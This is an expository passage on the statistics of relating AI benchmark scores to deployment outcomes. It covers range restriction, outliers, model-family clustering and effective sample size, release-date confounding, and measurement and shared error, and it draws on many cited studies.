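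Real sets of models can be this narrow. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) studied shortened versions of benchmarks. Across 470 models, scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro ranged from 10 to 59. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most scores were between 27 and 40, and 51% of pairs were within five points of each other. A 25-question version could not reliably reproduce the full test's order for those pairs. Both versions test the same thing, so the disagreement came from measurement noise. The top model was more than five points away from two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was that far from only one-third. This may be why Perlitz and colleagues found the least agreement in the middle of the ranking.

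A missing correlation may result from having too few models rather than too narrow a range of scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper argues that the five models from before 2025 covered too small a range of coding scores, 16.8 to 49.0, to show the relationship. But that range is 32 points wide, compared with 39 for the 29 later models, so the small number of models is a more likely reason. The paper also reports that the correlation held in smaller sets of models, but two of its three checks removed only two models each.

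### Outliers and tiers that create a correlation

A few very weak or very strong models can have the opposite effect and produce a high correlation where there is otherwise none. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined a 2019 competition that judged automatic metrics by how well they matched human ratings of machine translation systems. One metric, YiSi-2, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings of 22 English–German systems. Two of those systems were far worse than the rest, and without them the correlation was −0.01. The metric was useful for identifying very bad systems but not for choosing among the other 20.

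An outlier can also hide a relationship. YiSi-2 gave one poor English–Russian system a very high score, which lowered the metric's correlation from 0.13 to −0.77. For Gujarati–English, removing one outlier changed the correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

Routinely dropping outliers would be a mistake because it could hide serious errors, such as a metric giving a terrible system a high score. Mathur and colleagues therefore report the correlation with and without outliers. They identify outliers from the human ratings alone, so that a metric's errors cannot cause a system to be removed. They measure each system's distance from the median rating because a few extreme systems would distort the mean and standard deviation.

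With very few systems, the correlation can change sharply even without an outlier. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for groups of four consecutive systems in the German–English ranking. BLEU, a widely used metric, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups shared three systems. They judged that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics become unreliable for the best systems, as earlier work had concluded.

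Using ranks limits how much a very bad model can distort the correlation, because the worst model is only one place below the next, however bad it is. If metric and rating are unrelated across 20 models, adding two that come last on both raises rho only to 0.25. The effect is larger in small samples. Adding the same two models to ten others instead of 20 gives a rho of 0.42, and adding them to six gives 0.58.

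Tiers are a bigger problem for rank correlations. Suppose a set of twelve releases has six from an older generation and six from a newer one. Every newer model beats every older one on both the benchmark and the outcome, but within each generation the two rankings are unrelated. Rho is then 0.76, which is statistically significant with twelve releases. A benchmark that could only tell old models from new would therefore have a higher rho than the 0.60 in the twelve-release example, but it would not help a buyer choose among current models.

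### Open-weight and proprietary models

A set that mixes small open-weight models with large proprietary ones often has such tiers. *OMNIVCBENCH*, a 2026 benchmark by Li, Li and colleagues, tests how well models interpret figures from cell biology, using both multiple-choice questions and open questions scored by an AI grader. Across eleven models, the rho between the two formats was 0.96. Pearson's correlation was also about 0.96 among the seven open-weight models, but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. All four proprietary models beat all seven open-weight models in both formats, and Li and colleagues note that this separation contributes to the overall result.

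The data cannot show that the multiple-choice format fails for strong models. The Pearson correlation falls from 0.94 across all eleven models to 0.21 among the four proprietary ones, but the spread of multiple-choice scores among the proprietary models is only about 38% of the spread across all eleven. This range restriction alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.73. The rest of the fall could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.21 from four models runs from −0.94 to 0.97.

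In another 2026 benchmark, by contrast, rankings agreed more among commercial models than among open-source ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared how models rank on individual finance skills with how they rank overall. In corporate finance, the average correlation was 0.84 for commercial models and 0.70 for open-source ones. In personal finance, the figures were 0.80 and 0.64. A result from one group of models may therefore not hold in the other.

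This limits what studies of open-weight models can show about the models that most companies buy. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, using eleven open-weight models from four families. Each benchmark's average tau with the other four in its subject ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for the science test ARC and the knowledge test SuperGPQA. The paper lists the lack of proprietary models as a limitation.

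The models in *Benchmark²* also ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and their scores on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 0% to 62%. With differences that large, most reasonable benchmarks should agree fairly well. The study counts a tau above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low, but with eleven models a single tau of 0.70 has an interval from 0.36 to 0.88. Averaging over four other benchmarks removes some noise, but not the uncertainty from using the same eleven models throughout.

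Qian and colleagues tested a shortened version of their benchmarks on three models not used to build it. Those models moved by about one place on average in a ranking of 14. This is encouraging, but all three came from a family closely related to one already in the study. They also ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the smallest came last on everything. Ranking a new proprietary model against close rivals would be a much harder test.

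Choosing different models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a rho of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 models with more detailed public results, rho was −0.64. That subset is still far larger than any deployment study, but an analyst who had only those models would have concluded that models good at one benchmark tend to be bad at the other.

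Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. Larger models do better on both tests, which produces a positive correlation in a set with a wide range of sizes. But after they controlled for size, rho was still −0.63 in the subset and 0.32 in the full set, so size is only part of the explanation. How those 188 models came to be included must also matter, and the paper notes that well-known models are over-represented among them.

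Other correlations stay similar when the models change. The correlation (rho) between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried, including single families and large models only. A correlation found in one set of models may not hold in another, and the only way to find out is to compute it in both.

### Models that never reach users

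A model has a deployment outcome only if someone deployed it, and developers base that decision partly on benchmarks. Deployment studies therefore lack the models that scored too low to reach users, while comparisons between benchmarks can include them. The practitioners whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks more often to reject models than to choose them, and those rejections do not appear in a study of deployed models.

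A benchmark that is good at screening out weak models can still correlate much less strongly with deployment outcomes among the models that are released. The range-restriction formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer's candidates have normally distributed benchmark scores and it releases only the top half. The spread of scores among the released models is then about 60% of the spread among all candidates. A correlation of 0.90 across the candidates becomes 0.78 among the releases, and one of 0.60 becomes 0.41. If only the top tenth are released, the correlations fall to 0.65 and 0.29. The correlation of 0.60 in the twelve-release example would correspond to about 0.78 among all candidates if only the top half had been released.

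A gate that combines several measures can even create a negative correlation. If two abilities are unrelated across all candidates and the top half by their sum are released, the correlation among the releases is −0.47, because a released model that is weak in one ability must be strong in the other. If one of these measures is a benchmark and the other is a pilot with real users, a study of released models could find that higher benchmark scores go with worse deployment outcomes, although no such relationship exists among the candidates. The same mechanism might explain some of the negative correlations in the 188-model subset, if models became well known because of their overall scores.

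Developers also choose among near-identical variants of one model, which distorts the scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best. The winner's score is partly luck, which won't carry over to real use. The more similar the variants are, the less luck is involved, and identical variants would add none. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, a winner chosen from 27 related variants needs as large a lead to be convincing as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent models.

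A developer that tests 27 variants gains more from this than one that tests two, so the benchmark ranking partly reflects how many variants each developer tested. Small leads are doubtful even before accounting for hidden variants. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support.

Outsiders usually cannot correct for either kind of selection, because they don't know how many candidates there were or what scores the candidates got. The developer knows both, so it can at least apply the range-restriction formula. It can also collect the missing outcomes by giving some candidates to a small share of users before deciding which to release, as Microsoft did with candidate models for GitHub Copilot.

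### Which models should the correlation describe?

Whether a benchmark predicts deployment outcomes depends on which models are compared, and different readers need different comparisons. A benchmark's maker may want to show that it works across everything from small open-weight models to the largest proprietary ones. Perlitz and colleagues' advice to sample the whole range suits that purpose. A company choosing between three current models needs to know how well the benchmark predicts outcomes among close competitors, and a correlation across the whole range will usually overstate this. A developer deciding what to release cares about all its candidates, including those that will fail, so a correlation among released models may understate how well the benchmark works for that decision.

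Sha and Zhao give similar advice for their own data. Someone replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one can expect MATH and MuSR scores to rise together, but someone choosing among the models of 14 to 35 billion parameters in Sha and Zhao's subset should expect those that score higher on one benchmark to tend to score lower on the other, with a rho of −0.68.

Regulators and safety teams have the hardest question to answer, because they mostly want to know about models that don't exist yet. Past releases aren't a random sample of future ones, so using past results means assuming that benchmark results and deployment outcomes will be related in the same way for the next model. A new training method or kind of product could break that assumption. The most direct check is to predict each new release's deployment outcomes beforehand and then test the prediction, but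 this adds only one data point per release.

Researchers can make their choice of models much easier to judge by listing every model they considered and explaining why they left any out. They should also use their existing data to report the spread of benchmark scores alongside the correlation, and to show how the correlation changes when each model is removed in turn and when only the closest competitors remain.

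In the twelve-release example, suppose a buyer is considering only the newest model from each of the four developers, and the benchmark scores of those four are half as spread out as those of all twelve. The correlation of 0.60 across all twelve then corresponds to about 0.35 among the four, before allowing for sampling error. The buyer can't check this with only four releases, since detecting a correlation of 0.35 with 80% power would take about 65 releases. The buyer therefore has to use all twelve and assume that the same relationship holds among the newest four.

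## Why releases from one family or period count for less

The intervals so far treat the twelve releases in the running example as independent. But the releases come from only four developers, and releases from one developer tend to do well or badly together. Releases from the same few months can also resemble each other, whoever made them. Either kind of resemblance means the study has less information than twelve unrelated releases would give, so the true correlation could be further from 0.60 than the interval of −0.02 to 0.89 suggests.

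### What releases from one developer share

A model family is a group of releases that share a developer, a base model or a training lineage. Developers usually reuse much of their training data from one release to the next, and often build several releases on one base model, the product of the first and longest stage of training. They also tend to reuse their methods for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. A strength or weakness that comes from the shared data, base model or post-training methods therefore affects the benchmark scores of several releases.

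Deployment outcomes are also similar because one developer's releases usually share a product, the tools around the model, and most of their customers. If those customers accept most suggestions without reading them closely, every release in that product will have a high acceptance rate, however good the model is.

The way a benchmark's questions are chosen can make related models look even more alike. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, used models from five developers to select its questions. That could lower the scores of those models and of relatives with the same weaknesses. To check this, *M-GATE* rescored each family on only the questions whose selection had not depended on that family. Grammar scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for those of DeepSeek and xAI, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain remained after the models used for selection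 were excluded, so their relatives had been losing points too.

### The effective number of releases

The table gives one set of ranks that fits the running example. It lists each developer's releases from oldest to newest, and rank 1 is the best.

| Developer | Benchmark ranks | Outcome ranks |
|---|---|---|
| W | 4, 2, 1 | 5, 7, 3 |
| X | 7, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Y | 10, 8, 6 | 12, 10, 9 |
| Z | 12, 11, 9 | 8, 6, 11 |

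The intraclass correlation is the share of a quantity's variation that lies between families rather than within them. It is 0 if releases from the same family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. It is about 0.79 for the benchmark ranks here and 0.75 for the outcome ranks.

To see what this does to the correlation, put both columns on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and multiply each release's two values together. The correlation is the average of these products. If the benchmark and the outcome are unrelated, the products add up to zero on average, but chance moves the sum up or down. To get the variance of the sum, take every release with itself and with every other release, and add up

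(correlation between their benchmark scores) × (correlation between their outcomes)

A release taken with itself contributes 1, and two releases from different families contribute 0. Two releases from the same family contribute the product of the two intraclass correlations. In families of size m, each release has m − 1 relatives, so clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × (benchmark's intraclass correlation) × (outcome's intraclass correlation)

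With families of three and a product of about 0.6, the variance is 2.2 times as large. The 12 releases therefore give the same precision as about 5.5 independent ones (12 divided by 2.2), which is called the effective number of releases. With 5.5 in place of 12, the earlier interval formula gives roughly −0.57 to 0.97. The result is also no longer close to significant, since even six independent releases would need a rho of 0.886.

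Clustering matters here only if both the benchmark scores and the outcomes are clustered. Suppose a developer's three releases all have high benchmark scores. If their outcomes are also high because of one piece of luck, such as an easy-going customer base, that luck counts three times in favour of the benchmark. Luck that is separate for each release tends to cancel out. The table shows the effect of clustering on the twelve releases.

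| Benchmark's intraclass correlation | Outcome's intraclass correlation | Effective number of releases | 95% interval around 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10.2 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.0 | −0.25 to 0.93 |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 5.5 | −0.57 to 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | −0.89 to 0.99 |

New developers add much more information than new releases from existing ones. With a product of 0.6, three further releases from W, X and Y would raise the effective number from 5.5 to 5.6, while one release from each of three new developers would raise it to 7.7. The effective number cannot go above about 6.7 however many models the original four developers release. Detecting a true rho of 0.60 with 80% power took 23 independent releases, but would take about 51 if 17 developers released three each.

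The effective number of releases depends on what is being estimated. For a simple average, the formula uses only one intraclass correlation, and the twelve releases would count as about 4.7. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2018) discusses the same problem for related species and cites a case in which 49 mammal species gave as much information about a trait's average as 6 independent species would. The figure of 6 would be wrong for a correlation between two traits of the same 49 species.

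The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- The benchmark and the outcome are unrelated. The formula is only approximate if a real relationship exists, and more so if the relationship differs between and within families.
- All families are the same size. If one developer had six of the twelve releases and the others had two each, the effective number would be 4.3.
- Releases are equally similar in every family, and different families have nothing in common. Developers who train on one another's outputs break the second part.
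- The intraclass correlations are known. With four developers they are very uncertain, and the usual interval around the benchmark's 0.79 runs from about 0.30 to 0.98.

This sample size is also well outside the range on which Bonett and Wright tested the interval formula. The second decimal place of the limits, −0.57 and 0.97, is therefore meaningless, and the interval is best read as allowing almost any value.

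### How strongly releases cluster

Most of the evidence on family resemblance comes from models' answers to individual questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

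Having the same developer explained little of this. In a regression that also included the models' accuracy, it raised agreement by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. Accuracy mattered more than developer on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, whoever made them. Models from different developers can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

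*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found a clearer family effect among models that answer questions about images. It compared 17 models from eight families, question by question. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The correlation across families is high partly because a hard question is hard for most models. The largest family also included three fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which are much more closely related than most successive releases of a commercial model.

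Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found no distinguishable effect of model family on how similar models' errors were. They asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that cannot be looked up, and correlated the models' average errors across 529 questions. The correlation was 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for other pairs (p = 0.36). It was slightly higher for pairs from the same generation, at 0.871 against 0.824 for other pairs (p = 0.02). The researchers note that the cause of these correlations is unclear, because similar training text, odd questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce them.

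The p-values in both studies are too small. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, but pairs that share a model are not independent, and both studies used a test that assumes they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which has 703 pairs from 38 models, avoids this by computing its intervals from resamples of whole models, each kept with all of its pairs.

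Agreement on individual questions is only indirect evidence about the intraclass correlation, which depends on each release's overall result. Suppose a large model misses 10 questions out of 100, and its smaller sibling misses the same 10 and 40 others. Their errors overlap as much as possible, but they score 90 and 50. Two unrelated models could both score 80 while missing entirely different questions. Deployment outcomes, such as the share of suggestions users accept, aren't measured on a shared list of questions.

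Studies of overall scores come closer to measuring the quantity used in the formula. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Depending on which models they included, the developer explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, and 32% to 47% came from differences between models that developer, date and training compute did not explain. Even among one developer's models, some used compute 41 times as efficiently as others.

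If both columns had an intraclass correlation of 0.34, the top of that range, the twelve releases would count as about 9.7, so a product of 0.6 may be too high. But the study's figures probably understate how alike one developer's main releases are. Mertens and colleagues count the effect of training compute separately, although a developer that can afford large models tends to release several of them. They also combine the smaller developers into three groups, and their data include models of very different sizes. Outcomes may cluster more than scores do, because the releases share a product and its users. It makes sense to report the effective number of releases for several values of the product of the two correlations.

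Families also differ in what they are good at. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzed the scores of many models on many benchmarks and found that a single general factor captured about half of the variation. A second factor, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the agent end were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. If a study used a mathematics benchmark to predict success at agent tasks, all of the Claude models could do better than their scores suggest for the same reason, so the five would be closer to one exception to the benchmark's ranking than to five separate ones.

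### Release dates

Time is a second source of dependence. Later models are usually better at almost everything, so any two measures that improve over the years will correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. In a newsletter on the same data, Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose few results cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

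Put the developers aside and suppose that, across the twelve releases, the benchmark and the outcome each correlate 0.70 with release date. The partial correlation estimates how strongly they are related among releases of the same date. It subtracts the part that the date could produce by itself, 0.70 × 0.70, and rescales the rest:

(0.60 − 0.49) / √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.49)) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

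The interval around the correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.45 to 0.73, and detecting a correlation that small with 80% power would take more than 160 releases. On this reading, most of the 0.60 correlation comes from both columns rising over time. The outcome might have risen because the product improved, because users learned to write better prompts, or because people who disliked it left.

The argument against adjusting for release date is that newer models really are better, and a good benchmark should reflect that. Suppose the benchmark and the outcome are both imperfect measures of one real ability, which has a correlation of 0.90 with release date. If the benchmark and the outcome each correlate 0.77 with the ability, they will correlate about 0.60 with each other and 0.70 with the date, as above. The benchmark would then be measuring the right thing, and the adjustment would remove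 most of the evidence that it does. The three correlations are the same under either account, so we can't use them to tell which is true.

Adjusting for something this central can remove nearly all of a correlation. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between pairs of tasks across 45 models. The correlation fell to 0.09 after adjusting for each model's general ability, measured by its average on the remaining tasks. The adjustment removed the main thing the tasks had in common, but a model's score on one task was still just as useful for predicting its score on another. Release date partly tracks the same general ability, as the next section explains.

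Which correlation to use depends on the decision. The partial correlation is closer to what someone needs when choosing among models released this spring, because their release dates barely differ. The unadjusted correlation is more useful for deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model, since a benchmark that tracks progress over time helps with that decision, provided the product and its users have not changed much in the meantime. A study can report both. Adjusting for developer and date together is rarely practical, because estimating four developer averages and one time trend from twelve releases uses five of the twelve degrees of freedom.

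### Remedies with four or five families

The simplest remedy is to keep one release per base model or per developer. The remaining rows are closer to independent, but very few remain, and the result depends on which release the analyst keeps. In the table of ranks above, the four newest releases give a rho of 0.80, the four oldest give 0.60, and the four in the middle give 0.00. The analyst therefore needs to choose the rule in advance. Yang and Chen did this for the definition of a family in their study of leaderboards. Before computing any correlation, they decided to group models that had the same organization and a shared series name.

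Averaging each developer's ranks uses all of the data and avoids that choice. In the example, the averages have a rho of 0.60, but with four points a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance 42% of the time. A related method keeps every row but gives less weight to those from large families. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text, and divides each result's weight by the number of algorithms in its family. In a study of releases, this would stop a developer with many releases from dominating the result, but it wouldn't add any developers.

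Leaving out developers W, X, Y and Z one at a time gives rho values of 0.55, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.63, so no single family created the correlation. But any two of these subsets share two of their three developers, so the similarity of the values is very little evidence of what rho would be for four other developers. An analyst should not present the range from 0.48 to 0.63 as a confidence interval.

A permutation test can also account for families by keeping each developer's three outcomes together, in order, and shuffling only which developer they are assigned to. With four developers, there are 24 arrangements. In the example, seven of them give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.60, so the p-value is 7/24, or 0.29. The ordinary test shuffles all twelve outcomes individually, which breaks up the families and makes 0.60 look significant, with a p-value just under 0.05.

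*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated worlds, used the same approach to compare its scores with three sets of forecasting results. Across 20 results from ten models, the correlation was 0.73, and shuffling with each model's results kept together gave a p-value of 0.009. But it shuffled models rather than families, and the paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates don't account for similarity within families. One of the three comparisons had only four models, too few for any correlation to be significant in a two-sided test. A study with four families has much the same problem, however many releases each family contains. Shuffling whole families also requires families of equal size, which real families seldom are.

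Resampling whole families works better when there are more of them. Lowmanstone and colleagues resampled 16 families of datasets to check that no family was driving their result. With four developers, there are only 35 different resamples, and each developer is missing from about a third of the draws.

A random-effects model estimates two correlations. It splits each release's score into an overall average, a deviation shared by the whole family, and a deviation specific to that release, and it splits the outcome the same way. It then estimates how score and outcome correlate across the family deviations and, separately, across the release-specific ones.

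Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows with data from 1,182 languages that correlations between families can differ greatly from those within them. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The correlation was 0.39 when each language was treated as independent, but a model with family effects put it at 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Jäger concludes that the number of speakers has no direct effect on the number of sounds, and that other factors, probably geography and historical accident, shaped both. A benchmark with this pattern could help distinguish between developers but would not help in choosing between two models from the same developer. Its correlation with outcomes might even come entirely from the developers' products and customers.

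A simple version of this split for the twelve releases gives a correlation of 0.67 between developers and 0.30 within them. Neither estimate is precise enough to use, because the first comes from only four points and the interval around the second runs from about −0.47 to 0.81. A Bayesian version of the model would still give an estimate, but with four families it would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

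Family effects are also crude, as Jäger points out. They treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, since all three are Indo-European, and they assume the same degree of similarity within every family. Applied to AI models, they would treat a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy as no closer than two generations of the same brand. Biologists instead use a family tree, in which two species are expected to be less alike the farther apart they are along the branches. Jäger applies such phylogenetic methods to languages, and they fit the data far better than family effects alone.

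A tree of AI models would be hard to draw, because developers of proprietary models rarely publish which earlier release each model was based on. A model can also have several parents, for example when a developer trains it on the outputs of a competitor's model. Jäger built a tree of languages from similarities between word lists rather than from recorded history, and a tree of models could be built from similarities between their errors. But when Bugaud grouped the 17 image models this way, the groups matched the real families only moderately, scoring 0.42 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Even with a perfect tree, a study of four developers would have only four main branches.

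## How measurement error and shared error distort the correlation

The calculations so far treat every benchmark score and deployment outcome as exact, but each would have been slightly different with other questions, users or graders. Unrelated errors in the scores and outcomes lower the correlation, while an error that affects both can raise it. The 0.60 in the twelve-release example could therefore be too low or too high.

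### The two parts of an observed correlation

The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between releases that would reappear in a repeat of the measurement:

reliability = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, split each measured value into a true value, an error that affects only that measure, and an error that affects both. They study chemical analyses of biological samples, where a slip in preparing one sample can shift the readings for every substance in it. A grader with a taste for one developer's answers can do the same to that developer's benchmark scores and deployment outcomes. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

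observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂) + error correlation × √((1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the benchmark and the outcome. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation in a very large sample and approximate for Spearman's rho.

Suppose the benchmark in the twelve-release example has a reliability of 0.8 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.6. The first square root is 0.69 and the second is 0.28. If the errors are independent, the second term disappears and the true correlation is 0.60/0.69, or 0.87. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they contribute 0.14 of the observed 0.60, and the true correlation is 0.46/0.69, or 0.66. An error correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, when half of each measure's error variance comes from a common source.

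| Correlation between the errors | True correlation behind an observed 0.60 |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.46 |

The first row would apply if, say, the benchmark's grader marked down long answers and users rewarded them.

When both measures are equally reliable, the observed correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and the correlation between the errors. If both reliabilities are 0.7, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Shared error therefore raises the observed correlation above the true one only if the errors correlate more strongly than the true values do, which happens most easily when the benchmark predicts the outcome poorly. At these reliabilities, a benchmark unrelated to the outcome would still show a correlation of 0.15 if the errors correlated at 0.5.

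Adding releases doesn't remove either distortion. Saccenti and colleagues point out that some errors do not cancel as the sample grows, so a larger study gives a narrower interval around the wrong value. They also show that with only five samples of fish extract and one randomly chosen reading of each, noise could put the correlation between two signals anywhere from −1 to 1.

### What counts as a repeat

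An analyst can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its questions into random halves, scoring every release on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. That result describes half a benchmark. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full length:

reliability of k measurements combined = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one. Halves that correlate at 0.67 imply a reliability of 0.80 for the whole benchmark. The same method works for the outcome if the analyst splits each release's users at random, and halves that correlate at 0.43 imply 0.60.

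Having more users per release doesn't add releases, but it makes each outcome more reliable. Four times as many users would raise the outcome's reliability from 0.60 to 0.86. If the errors are independent, the formula then gives an expected correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.60, and detecting it with 80% power would take 16 releases instead of 23. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that psychologists can make up for an unreliable test by recruiting more people, and that raising reliability above 0.80 has only a limited effect on results. Someone comparing AI releases can seldom find more of them, so precise outcomes matter more here than in most psychology.

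Splitting questions or users measures only the noise that comes from the choice of questions or users. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small open-weight models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. In either setting, two halves of the questions would have agreed closely because they used the same prompt, so the benchmark would have looked reliable. Li and Ni therefore advise researchers to decide before the analysis which features of a test to treat as interchangeable, such as the wording of the instructions, and to average over those. They report results separately for any setting that changes the question, such as the number of worked examples.

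A fixed grader causes a similar problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, with the correct marks known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each answer against a ten-point checklist. On the 180 answers with usable marks, the judge got 4.7% of its decisions wrong. A standard reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The coefficient could not reveal the judge's mistakes because one judge, with one prompt, had marked everything. A mistake that a judge repeats throughout an answer looks like a real property of that answer and can raise the coefficient.

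Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, for the same reason that a narrow range lowers a correlation. If a benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, its reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. Among close competitors whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3, the same benchmark has a reliability of 9/13, or 0.69. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. A reliability figure from a leaderboard of very different models is therefore too high for a shortlist of similar ones.

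### Where shared error comes from

The most obvious source of shared error is a common grader. The judge in Zhu's experiment was lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer, but refused credit for only 0.1% of the points present. Many of the missing points had been replaced by sentences about something closely related, so a model that writes about related things without answering the question would gain from this leniency whenever this judge graded it. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations used an AI grader to detect misbehaviour after release. If a benchmark used that grader too, a release whose misbehaviour it tended to miss would look better than it was both on the benchmark and in deployment.

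Overlapping prompts have a similar effect. A company may build its benchmark from its own users' conversations and then measure the outcome on many of the same conversations. If coding questions happen to be over-represented, releases that are good at coding gain on both measures. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that models tend to succeed or fail on related prompts together, and that giving the prompts different weights changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

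Contamination, which happens when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, usually lowers the correlation with deployment, because it raises the benchmark score but does little for real users. It becomes shared error if the outcome comes from a user study built on well-known public problems. Two benchmarks can also share it, since a developer that let one set of questions into its training data may have let in another, and in that case their agreement is a poor reason to trust either.

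Answer style is harder to classify. Long, confident and neatly formatted answers may earn higher marks from a grader and more votes from users. If the company wants to know which model its users will prefer, their taste for such answers is part of the outcome. But if votes are a stand-in for whether people got their problem solved, that taste is an error shared by the votes and the grader. What users prefer can differ greatly from what helps them. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers' preferences did not track how much the models helped them.

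Li and Ni measured shared error directly in image classification. They trained classifiers and computed two scores of how difficult each training image was. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimated correlation, and one of 0.6 added 0.29. To address this, they took the two scores from different runs. A deployment study can similarly use different graders for the benchmark and the outcome, and draw the benchmark's prompts from users who do not contribute to the outcome.

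### Why dividing by estimated reliabilities fails

If the errors are independent, dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) gives the true correlation. Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904. It works well when the reliabilities R₁ and R₂ are known, but analysts have only estimates, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can give a result far from the true correlation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated typical psychology experiments with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

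Using real data, Li and Ni correlated their two difficulty scores within each of 100 classes of images, with about 500 images per class. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, and the most extreme value was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

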